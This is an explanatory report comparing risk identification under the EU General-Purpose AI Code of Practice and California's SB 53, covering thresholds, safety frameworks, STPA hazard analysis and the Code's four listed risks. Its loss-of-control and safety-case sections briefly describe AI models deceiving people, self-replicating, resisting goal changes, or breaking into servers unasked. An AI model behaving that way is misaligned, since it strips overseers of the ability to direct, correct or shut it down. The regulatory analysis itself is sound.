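# Fixed Risk Lists and Open-Ended Risk Identification in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53

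## What do the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 cover?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are two sets of rules from 2025 for companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Code is voluntary and helps these companies meet binding duties under the European Union's AI Act, while SB 53 is a state statute. Both deal with severe, large-scale harm, such as harm from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that evades its developer's control. Under both, developers write down how they assess and manage such risks. They differ in how developers identify these risks. Signatories of the Code must assess four named risks and also run a structured search for others. SB 53 uses a definition of catastrophic risk that covers three kinds of dangerous model conduct, and its text contains no general duty to look for other risks.

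### Which models the AI Act covers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview calls the Act the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. Much of the Act concerns finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and grades them by the risk of their use. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose AI models that can underlie them. Article 3(63), as given on the Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

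The EU rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure for classifying models. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, according to the PubAffairs Bruxelles notice *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest this.

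It is uncertain how many companies the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or explore capability-based tests.

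Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use those products.

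The condition about capabilities narrows the definition considerably. A harm that a small, old model could cause just as easily is hard to fit under Article 3(65), however common it is. But the definition is broad about effects, since it lists interests to protect without specifying any weapon, technology or chain of events.

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties. As the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets them out, a provider must:

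- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
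- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not list risks, so a provider relying only on the statute would have to work out for itself which risks meet the definition. Article 56, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, leaves much of that work to codes of practice, which should cover, where appropriate, "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level".

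### Who wrote the Code and what signing it does

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to a Commission Q&A page, they worked through three rounds of consultation, more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Nine of the thirteen wrote the safety chapter and are named on the cover of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on identifying and assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigations, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance inside companies.

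No company has to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers, but following a code of practice does not. Commentators sometimes miss this difference. A law firm writing on Mondaq, for instance, wrongly held that signatories should enjoy a "presumption of compliance" with the duties that the Code covers. The Code's own statement of objectives states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a provider had followed the Code and still fallen short of Article 55.

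Article 56(6) also allows the Commission to take the stronger step of approving a code through an implementing act and giving it "general validity" across the Union. This Code has instead received an adequacy assessment. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

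Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Providers that don't sign must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. They may also receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

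The Commission lists twenty-one companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that month that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta had still not signed a year later, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

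The safety chapter probably does not currently apply to many of the signatories on the list. The list has twenty-one names, which is more than the drafters' estimate for all providers with systemic-risk duties, including those that have not signed, and several of the signatories are small companies.

The duties bind both signatories and non-signatories. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed. The Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, which according to Soares can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed other parts of the Act but left this enforcement date unchanged. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement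 of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027.

### Safety frameworks and Model Reports

A signatory records its work under the safety chapter mainly in two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, the company's standing account of how it assesses and manages severe risks across its models. It must describe and justify how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which usually means setting systemic risk tiers. A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined at least in terms of model capabilities. As a hypothetical example, a company might set one tier at the point where a model gives a novice real help in producing a known pathogen. The framework outlines the safeguards needed for each tier and gives the company's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier its existing models have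 reached. It also assigns responsibility for these tasks within the company.

A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. After releasing a model, the signatory must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for instance after a serious incident.

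The other document is the Model Report, which covers a particular model and which the signatory sends to the AI Office before placing that model on the market. It describes the model and its expected uses, but its core is a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the signatory has allowed for errors in its own testing. The signatory must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

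The report is based on a four-step process. The signatory identifies the systemic risks from the model, analyses each one, determines whether the risks are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again from identification. It may proceed with the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptability but must justify them to the AI Office.

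### SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, available in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The threshold is ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside the California statute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine whom the statute covers.

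Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

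SB 53 places its fuller duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

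SB 53 works mainly by disclosure. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and the statute sets no maximum level of risk and requires no state approval before a release. But a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes its own commitments legally binding, with civil penalties for violations. An EU Model Report goes to a regulator that must keep trade secrets confidential, whereas anyone can read a California framework or transparency report, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

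### Lists and searches

A rule-maker can give developers a fixed list of risks to test for. This makes compliance fairly easy to check and prevents a developer from quietly dropping an awkward subject, but the list is limited by what the rule-maker knew when it wrote the list. Alternatively, a rule-maker can require each developer to start from broad kinds of harm, gather evidence about its model and past incidents, and work out which risks could arise. This search can find dangers that no rule-maker foresaw, but it depends on how hard the developer looks, and a company about to release a product has little commercial reason to find new problems with it. Outsiders may also struggle to tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one.

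The choice matters because developers don't set out to test for risks that nobody has named. Under the Code, the later steps apply to "each identified systemic risk", so a risk missed at the identification stage gets no evaluation of its own, no tier and no safeguards, and the Model Report will contain no argument that it is acceptable. Testers may still find it by chance while looking for something else. SB 53 similarly ties its framework and assessment duties to the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Threats to fundamental rights show why identification matters under the Code. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it cited them, alongside the Code's four named risks, as an example of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. Because they are not among those four, a signatory that treated them as a separate systemic risk would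 have to identify them through its own search.

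## What do safety engineers object to when developers choose their own threat models?

Safety engineers for aircraft or nuclear plants usually start with the harm a system must not cause, then work out the conditions under which it could cause that harm and use them to guide their tests. Several engineers have objected that AI developers skip most of this work and instead build their tests around a few threat models they have picked. A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, and usually names an actor, a capability and a route. For example, a terrorist might grow a virus with a chatbot's help. The critics disagree about how realistic some of these threats are, but they all object that developers don't show how they chose them, so outsiders can't tell what they left out.

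### How developers usually decide what to test

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure in developers' early safety frameworks. A developer chooses a domain, such as biological weapons, and defines a dangerous capability in it. The developer tests its model for that capability and sets a threshold above which it must add safeguards. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing serious harm (an "inability argument").

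This procedure gives testers a concrete question and concentrates their effort on the worst outcomes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concedes that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know where people will use it, and calls it plausible to consider worst cases instead. But when Bloomfield and Rushby looked at the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, they found no explanation of how anyone had chosen these worst cases. Other well-known studies had considered uses in healthcare, law and education and identified very different hazards.

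Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that shows the difficulty. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They then divide this into capability "red lines" and argue that a model that crosses none of them is safe enough. The argument works only if the red lines cover every likely route to 1,000 deaths. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case must justify its choice of thresholds, and their sketch includes a risk identification report with external verification, but it does not specify how the developer should identify the risks.

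### Who objects to what

Feakins, Habli and Morgan are the most sympathetic critics. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they want AI developers to use safety cases but think current ones start too late. Developers tend to argue, just before release, that a model is safe because it showed no dangerous behaviour in tests. Aircraft makers test too, but their argument for safety rests on design decisions they made and recorded throughout development. Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which harms count. Some AI safety researchers limit their analysis to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal would then count as a hazard only if the damage reached that scale.

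The safety engineers' own worked example starts from two dangers that AI safety researchers had already named: CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. It shows how to argue that a developer has these two under control, but not how to find new risks.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked for decades on the assurance of critical systems, focus on how developers select hazards. Of the eight steps in the engineering process they describe, they consider three the most important and prone to failure: analysing hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them, and assembling the overall case. They also want developers to study ordinary harms as well as extreme ones, because a minor risk may become intolerable when a widely used model repeats it many times.

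Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a more political objection. Writing mainly about military uses, they accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with capability tests. In their view, this lets companies decide how much risk the public must bear. They regard much of the concern about autonomous or existential threats as speculative, whereas Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as a proper subject for a safety case. Feakins and colleagues also see developers' capability levels as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels, which are industry targets for how reliably a safety function must work. Khlaaf and Myers West in effect reject this comparison because the frameworks lack the numerical targets and public deliberation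 that would justify it.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes furthest, calling safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron". He argues that safety is a property of a whole system of technology, people and organisations, so nobody can establish it for a model alone. He was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks by 96 experts, and noted that it did not discuss how complete its risk lists were or how the experts had decided what to include.

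Dobbe takes this view of safety from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Her recent work, such as *Safety-III* (2026), concerns healthcare and other complex systems. She has contributed to the dispute about AI mainly through a theory of accidents and a method based on it, which other researchers have begun to apply to AI.

### How STPA works

The method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) works through the example of an automatic train door in detail.

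The first step is to list losses, the outcomes that stakeholders want to prevent, and to derive hazards from them. For the door, the losses are injuries to people who fall out of the train, are hit by a closing door or cannot escape in an emergency. A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions of its surroundings, leads to a loss. Thomas gives three:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
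- H-2: the doors open when the train is not at a station or not in line with the platform.
- H-3: passengers and staff cannot get out during an emergency.

None of these hazards includes a cause. "The door motor fails" would not qualify as a hazard, because it would point analysts to one cause before they had looked for others. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level, partly because omissions are harder for reviewers to notice in a longer list. Analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that the doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

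In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. Here a computer sends commands to the doors and receives signals back. A fuller diagram could add the driver, the railway company and the regulator.

In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command could be unsafe. The table gives an example of each from Thomas, with the hazard it leads to.

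| Command | Missing | Given in the wrong situation | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors | No command to open in an emergency (H-3) | Command to open while the train is moving (H-2) | Command to open comes late in an emergency (H-3) | Doors stop opening partway in an emergency (H-3) |
| Close doors | No command to close before departure (H-2) | Command to close with a person in the doorway (H-1) | Command to close before passengers finish boarding (H-1) | Doors do not close fully (H-2) |

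Thomas makes this step more systematic by describing each unsafe action in four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the context. Analysts can then list the contexts and check each one. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency, give eight contexts for every command.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. Suppose the computer closes the doors on a passenger because it has wrongly registered the doorway as clear. A sensor may have broken, or its signal may have arrived late. The designers may also never have included a signal for a blocked doorway, in which case the passenger gets hurt even though every component works as intended.

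Accidents of this kind are the main reason for the method. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

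In a less serious example, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of Washington state's car ferries set off the devices, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of the cars had failed, and nobody had attacked anything. An analyst who began with threat models might have considered car thieves but not the motion of a ferry.

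Similarly, each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a constraint for such cases: safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A capability test supplies part of the information needed to meet this constraint. Analysts must also ask who receives the result, how quickly that person can act, and what happens if the model improves after the test.

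### What researchers found when they tried it on AI

The evidence that hazard analysis helps with AI is encouraging but limited. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced them to STPA and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which analysts list how each component or step could fail and score each failure by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The interviews suggested that both methods could give useful structure to risk assessment, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the industry's fast pace. These were first impressions from people who had not yet used the methods on their own products.

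An earlier, smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues was less favourable. They interviewed eight participants and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems. They also found, as Rismani and colleagues recount, that teams lacked incentives to do the work and underestimated the effort involved.

Researchers have since moved from interviews to trials. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports a case study applying FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) carried out STPA on three systems: a simple statistical model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system and a text-to-image generator. They found that STPA's main concepts and steps applied to these systems with a few adaptations. The analysis helped them to detect hazards that arise when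 minor problems accumulate, and to trace each harm to someone able to reduce it. They used the experience to write a guideline for people without safety training, which they revised after four people tried an early draft.

Those results show that STPA is usable on quite different kinds of AI, but not how many real hazards it would catch, because the researchers did the analyses themselves and drew their conclusions by reflecting on the experience. They did not test whether another team would have found the same hazards, or whether a good brainstorming session would have done as well. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that on more advanced models the method can reveal causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

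### Five demands and the replies to them

The critics' objections amount to five demands on developers. The grouping is this report's, since no critic lists all five.

1. Start from losses, as Leveson and Thomas do.
2. Use a traceable method, so that others can follow the reasoning from a loss to a test. Bloomfield and Rushby call for a "systematic and open assessment" of hazards.
3. Cover the whole system of people, software and institutions, as Dobbe argues.
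4. Do not leave the selection of risks to the developer alone. Khlaaf and Myers West press this point hardest.
5. Revise the analysis after experience, which Feakins and colleagues expect throughout a system's life.

Developers could fairly answer that everyone already wants to prevent mass death, and that starting from a loss as broad as "loss of life" gives a tester very little guidance. A model that millions of people use for all sorts of tasks could lead to a death in an almost endless number of ways, and a company with limited staff can sensibly start with the ones experts fear most. STPA also lets analysts rank losses and deal with the worst first, but Leveson and Thomas advise them to write down any losses they deliberately exclude. A developer that starts from a threat model has no comparable record of what it set aside.

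One objection to requiring a traceable method is cost. Leveson (2024) claims in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that the systems approach is "orders of magnitude less expensive", and the handbook describes STPA as much cheaper than older methods. Both claims come from the method's own developers. Mylius cites a more concrete figure from a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

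That is a good result for the effort, but the pilot covered a much narrower subject than the safety of a general-purpose model. The amount of checking also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 contexts for each command, compared with eight for the train door. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts, partly to reduce engineers' workload and keep their results consistent. A developer that releases several models a year could also reuse much of its analysis, because its staff, monitoring and release procedures probably change less than its models do.

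The other objection is that STPA depends on its analysts too. In 2012 Thomas wrote that it had so far been used ad hoc, without rigorous procedures, so he proposed a formal version. In his 2024 tutorial, *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, he still tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor. Even a skilled analyst works from a list of losses that somebody chose. In the train example, doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop do not count as hazardous, because the list covers injury but not inconvenience. Thomas notes that they would count if inconvenience were added.

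Even an industry as experienced as aviation still misses some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, which can result from a poor hazard analysis. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the danger from a single faulty sensor. A traceable method therefore cannot guarantee a complete list, but it lets a reviewer find where an omission occurred, which is hard to do when a developer simply announces its threat models.

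Dobbe argues that a safety analysis should cover the whole system because safety is different from reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because pilots have fresh measurements and training for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. In February 2025, while experts were still drafting the EU Code, Dobbe criticized the drafting process for assigning technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, because safety depends on how the two interact.

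A developer could reply that it does not run the hospitals, banks and governments that use its model. This reply has some support in the handbook, where Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can at least partly control. Much of society would then fall outside a developer's analysis. But the boundary would still include a good deal more than the model, including the developer's monitoring staff, its terms for business customers, its own internal use of the model and the managers who decide on release.

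Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the choice of threat models should not be left to developers. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks, while society decides which risks to accept. This is difficult in practice because developers know their models best. Buhl and colleagues see it as an advantage that safety cases draw on developers' expertise and resources, and they warn that regulators would need to build up the capacity to review the cases. Khlaaf and Myers West also observe that governments have not yet agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so somebody has to make a provisional choice.

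This reply is persuasive about who should carry out the analysis, but less so about who should decide what it covers. An outside body could define the losses and the acceptable level of risk and leave the technical work to the company. Adopting STPA would not ensure this, since Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses. A company could therefore follow all four steps correctly with a list of losses that suited its business.

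**Revising after experience.** Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that developers already publish test results, safety research and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. They consider these the beginnings of a hazard log, a running record of the hazards an organisation must deal with. A proper log would also link to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable hazard.

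The harder problem is that developers can't wait for the worst harms to happen and then learn from them. Aviation could build its methods on a long record of accidents, but accumulating a similar record of engineered pandemics would itself be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby note that safety against extreme risks requires failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, which are outside any individual's experience. For such risks, developers have to learn from smaller incidents and near misses, and still rely partly on threats that experts have only imagined.

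## Which four risks must every signatory assess, and how were they chosen?

The experts who drafted the EU Code chose some of the risks that signatories must assess. Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must assess all four for each of its models with systemic risk, even if it thinks they are unlikely.

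### What the four entries cover

The CBRN entry covers the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, for example by helping someone without laboratory training grow a pathogen. It could also significantly increase the impact of an attack, for example by helping a trained biologist make the pathogen spread more easily. The entry applies at every stage from a weapon's design to its use, but it does not define "significantly" or give a baseline. The natural baseline is what people could already do with textbooks, search engines and older models, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

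The cyber offence entry uses almost the same wording about barriers and impact as the CBRN entry. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and its examples include automatically finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Unlike the CBRN entry, it does not mention accidents. If a coding model brought down a hospital's network by mistake, that would not be an attack, so the developer would have to consider the danger under another heading.

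Loss of control, which does not require an attacker, covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model deceiving people, replicating itself or resisting changes to its goals. A model that helped a small group take over a government, as instructed, would fall outside this entry, because its users would still control it. It is less clear whether the entry covers a model that engineers could technically switch off but that hospitals and banks can no longer do without, because lawyers could argue either way about whether anyone can still "reliably" shut it down.

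Harmful manipulation means enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting either a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions. The entry gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The word "strategic" and the two kinds of target narrow the definition. If a chatbot gradually feeds a lonely user's delusions, the distortion may not be strategic, and the user fits neither kind of target. Even if this happened to thousands of users, a signatory could argue that it was a risk to public mental health, which the Code mentions elsewhere but does not include among the four.

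The entries can overlap. A model that broke into a company's servers without being asked could raise concerns about both cyber offence and loss of control. An entry can also cover more than its listed examples, since the Code's glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" as a non-exhaustive minimum.

### What a developer must do about a listed risk

Under Measure 2.1, point (2), a signatory must identify the four specified risks for every model, so it cannot argue that one of them falls outside the legal definition of systemic risk. After a structured search for other risks, the signatory decides whether each one meets that definition.

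Most of the Code's requirements for an identified risk are the same whether or not the risk is on the list. The signatory must write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may match the depth of this work to the risk, so a developer whose model is plainly poor at hacking can spend less effort assessing cyber offence than one whose model is good at it.

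Whether a risk is listed matters more when the signatory judges if the risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable systemic risk tiers. The signatory defines these by the model's capabilities and may add other measures, such as its propensities (what it tends to do). At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For an unlisted risk, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

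Suppose a developer sets three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lowest tier when it can find known flaws in simple programs, the middle tier when it can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and the highest when it can attack a well-defended network without help. If the developer's model were at the middle tier, the developer would satisfy the rule, since one tier remains above it. If a later model reached the highest tier, the developer would have to add a higher one.

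The rule ensures there is always a threshold the model has not yet reached, which encourages the developer to plan safeguards before it needs them. It does not set a level at which development must stop, so a developer could keep adding tiers as its models improved, provided it could still justify to the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

The exception for unlisted risks makes sense for a problem such as discrimination. A more capable model isn't necessarily more or less biased, so capability levels would reveal little about the risk. A developer might do better to limit how differently the model treats similar job applicants from different groups. Loss of control presents a similar difficulty because it depends heavily on what a model tends to do, but the Code allows no exception for it.

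### How the list changed between drafts

The first draft of the Code had a longer list of six types of risk, according to summaries by two law firms, Latham & Watkins and Gilbert + Tobin in *EU's draft AI Code*. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates that draft to 14 November 2024. The table tracks these types through to the final text of July 2025.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
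|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
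| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Example of another risk to consider | Example to use in the developer's own search |

The EU AI Office gave participants two weeks to comment on the first draft. In its feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), it asked what makes a risk systemic, which risks the drafters should add, and how they should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Participants had 500 characters for each of these answers and 2,000 for questions about transparency and copyright.

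The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the considerations its drafters used to choose the list. Some came from the legal definition, such as whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned whether the harm could happen quickly, set off further harms, be irreversible, or be caused by a few people. The drafters also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had shown that some aspect of it was measurable. They did not set out how each candidate risk fared against these considerations.

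That draft no longer listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The drafters had worried that models able to do such research could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The final Code still mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI, but only as a possible cause of loss of control. A model that made AI progress much faster while its developer kept full control would not clearly fall under any of the four risks.

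The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, removed discrimination from the list. The drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or other EU laws, dealt with them better. They also removed the practical considerations, which had probably favoured including discrimination because researchers could already measure bias and international bodies widely recognised it. Much older and simpler models can also discriminate, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

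The other entries also changed. The CBRN entry covered only attacks in the second draft, and the drafters added accidents in the third. Loss of control at first had to threaten large-scale harm or lead to another systemic risk, but the final version has no such condition. The manipulation entry became narrower in some respects. The final version omits the third draft's express coverage of large-scale fraud and of a model's own propensity to manipulate. It also omits the advice that developers treat the risk as present unless they could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that the model would enable certain manipulative techniques.

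The drafters also relaxed the rules on tiers. In the third draft they made tiers compulsory only for listed risks and dropped a requirement that all signatories use a "fixed and comparable scale". That draft still required at least one tier at which the developer would consider the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The final Code requires only a tier that the model has not reached.

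The treatment of unlisted risks changed most between the third draft and the final Code. The third draft put them in an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". Its main text required developers to select any that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities, but a note from the drafters described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess". The final Code requires every signatory to compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy, major accidents and concentration of power. The drafters also expanded the Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk to include capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

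### The dispute over fundamental rights

These late changes followed protests against the third draft. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had left rights in "regulatory limbo". The Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and others then joined CDT in an open letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Representatives of the EU's co-legislators, including the Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, had sent the Commission a similar complaint.

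The two sides disagreed first about the law. The drafters relied on the opening condition of the Act's definition, that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. When they published the final Code, they called this condition the core of the definition and asked the Commission to clarify that providers' duties apply only to risks that meet it. CDT replied that the definition also refers to fundamental rights, and that the Act's Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. In CDT's view, risk under the Act grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It argued that a familiar kind of bias could do far more damage in a model that thousands of other products rely on, and that developers should not first have to prove that a new capability caused it.

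CDT's reading suits the Act's broad aims but is hard to reconcile with its wording. In the definition, reach is a reason why a risk may have significant impact, not a substitute for the condition about capabilities. The legislators' letter is evidence of what some of them intended, but it can't remove that condition from the text.

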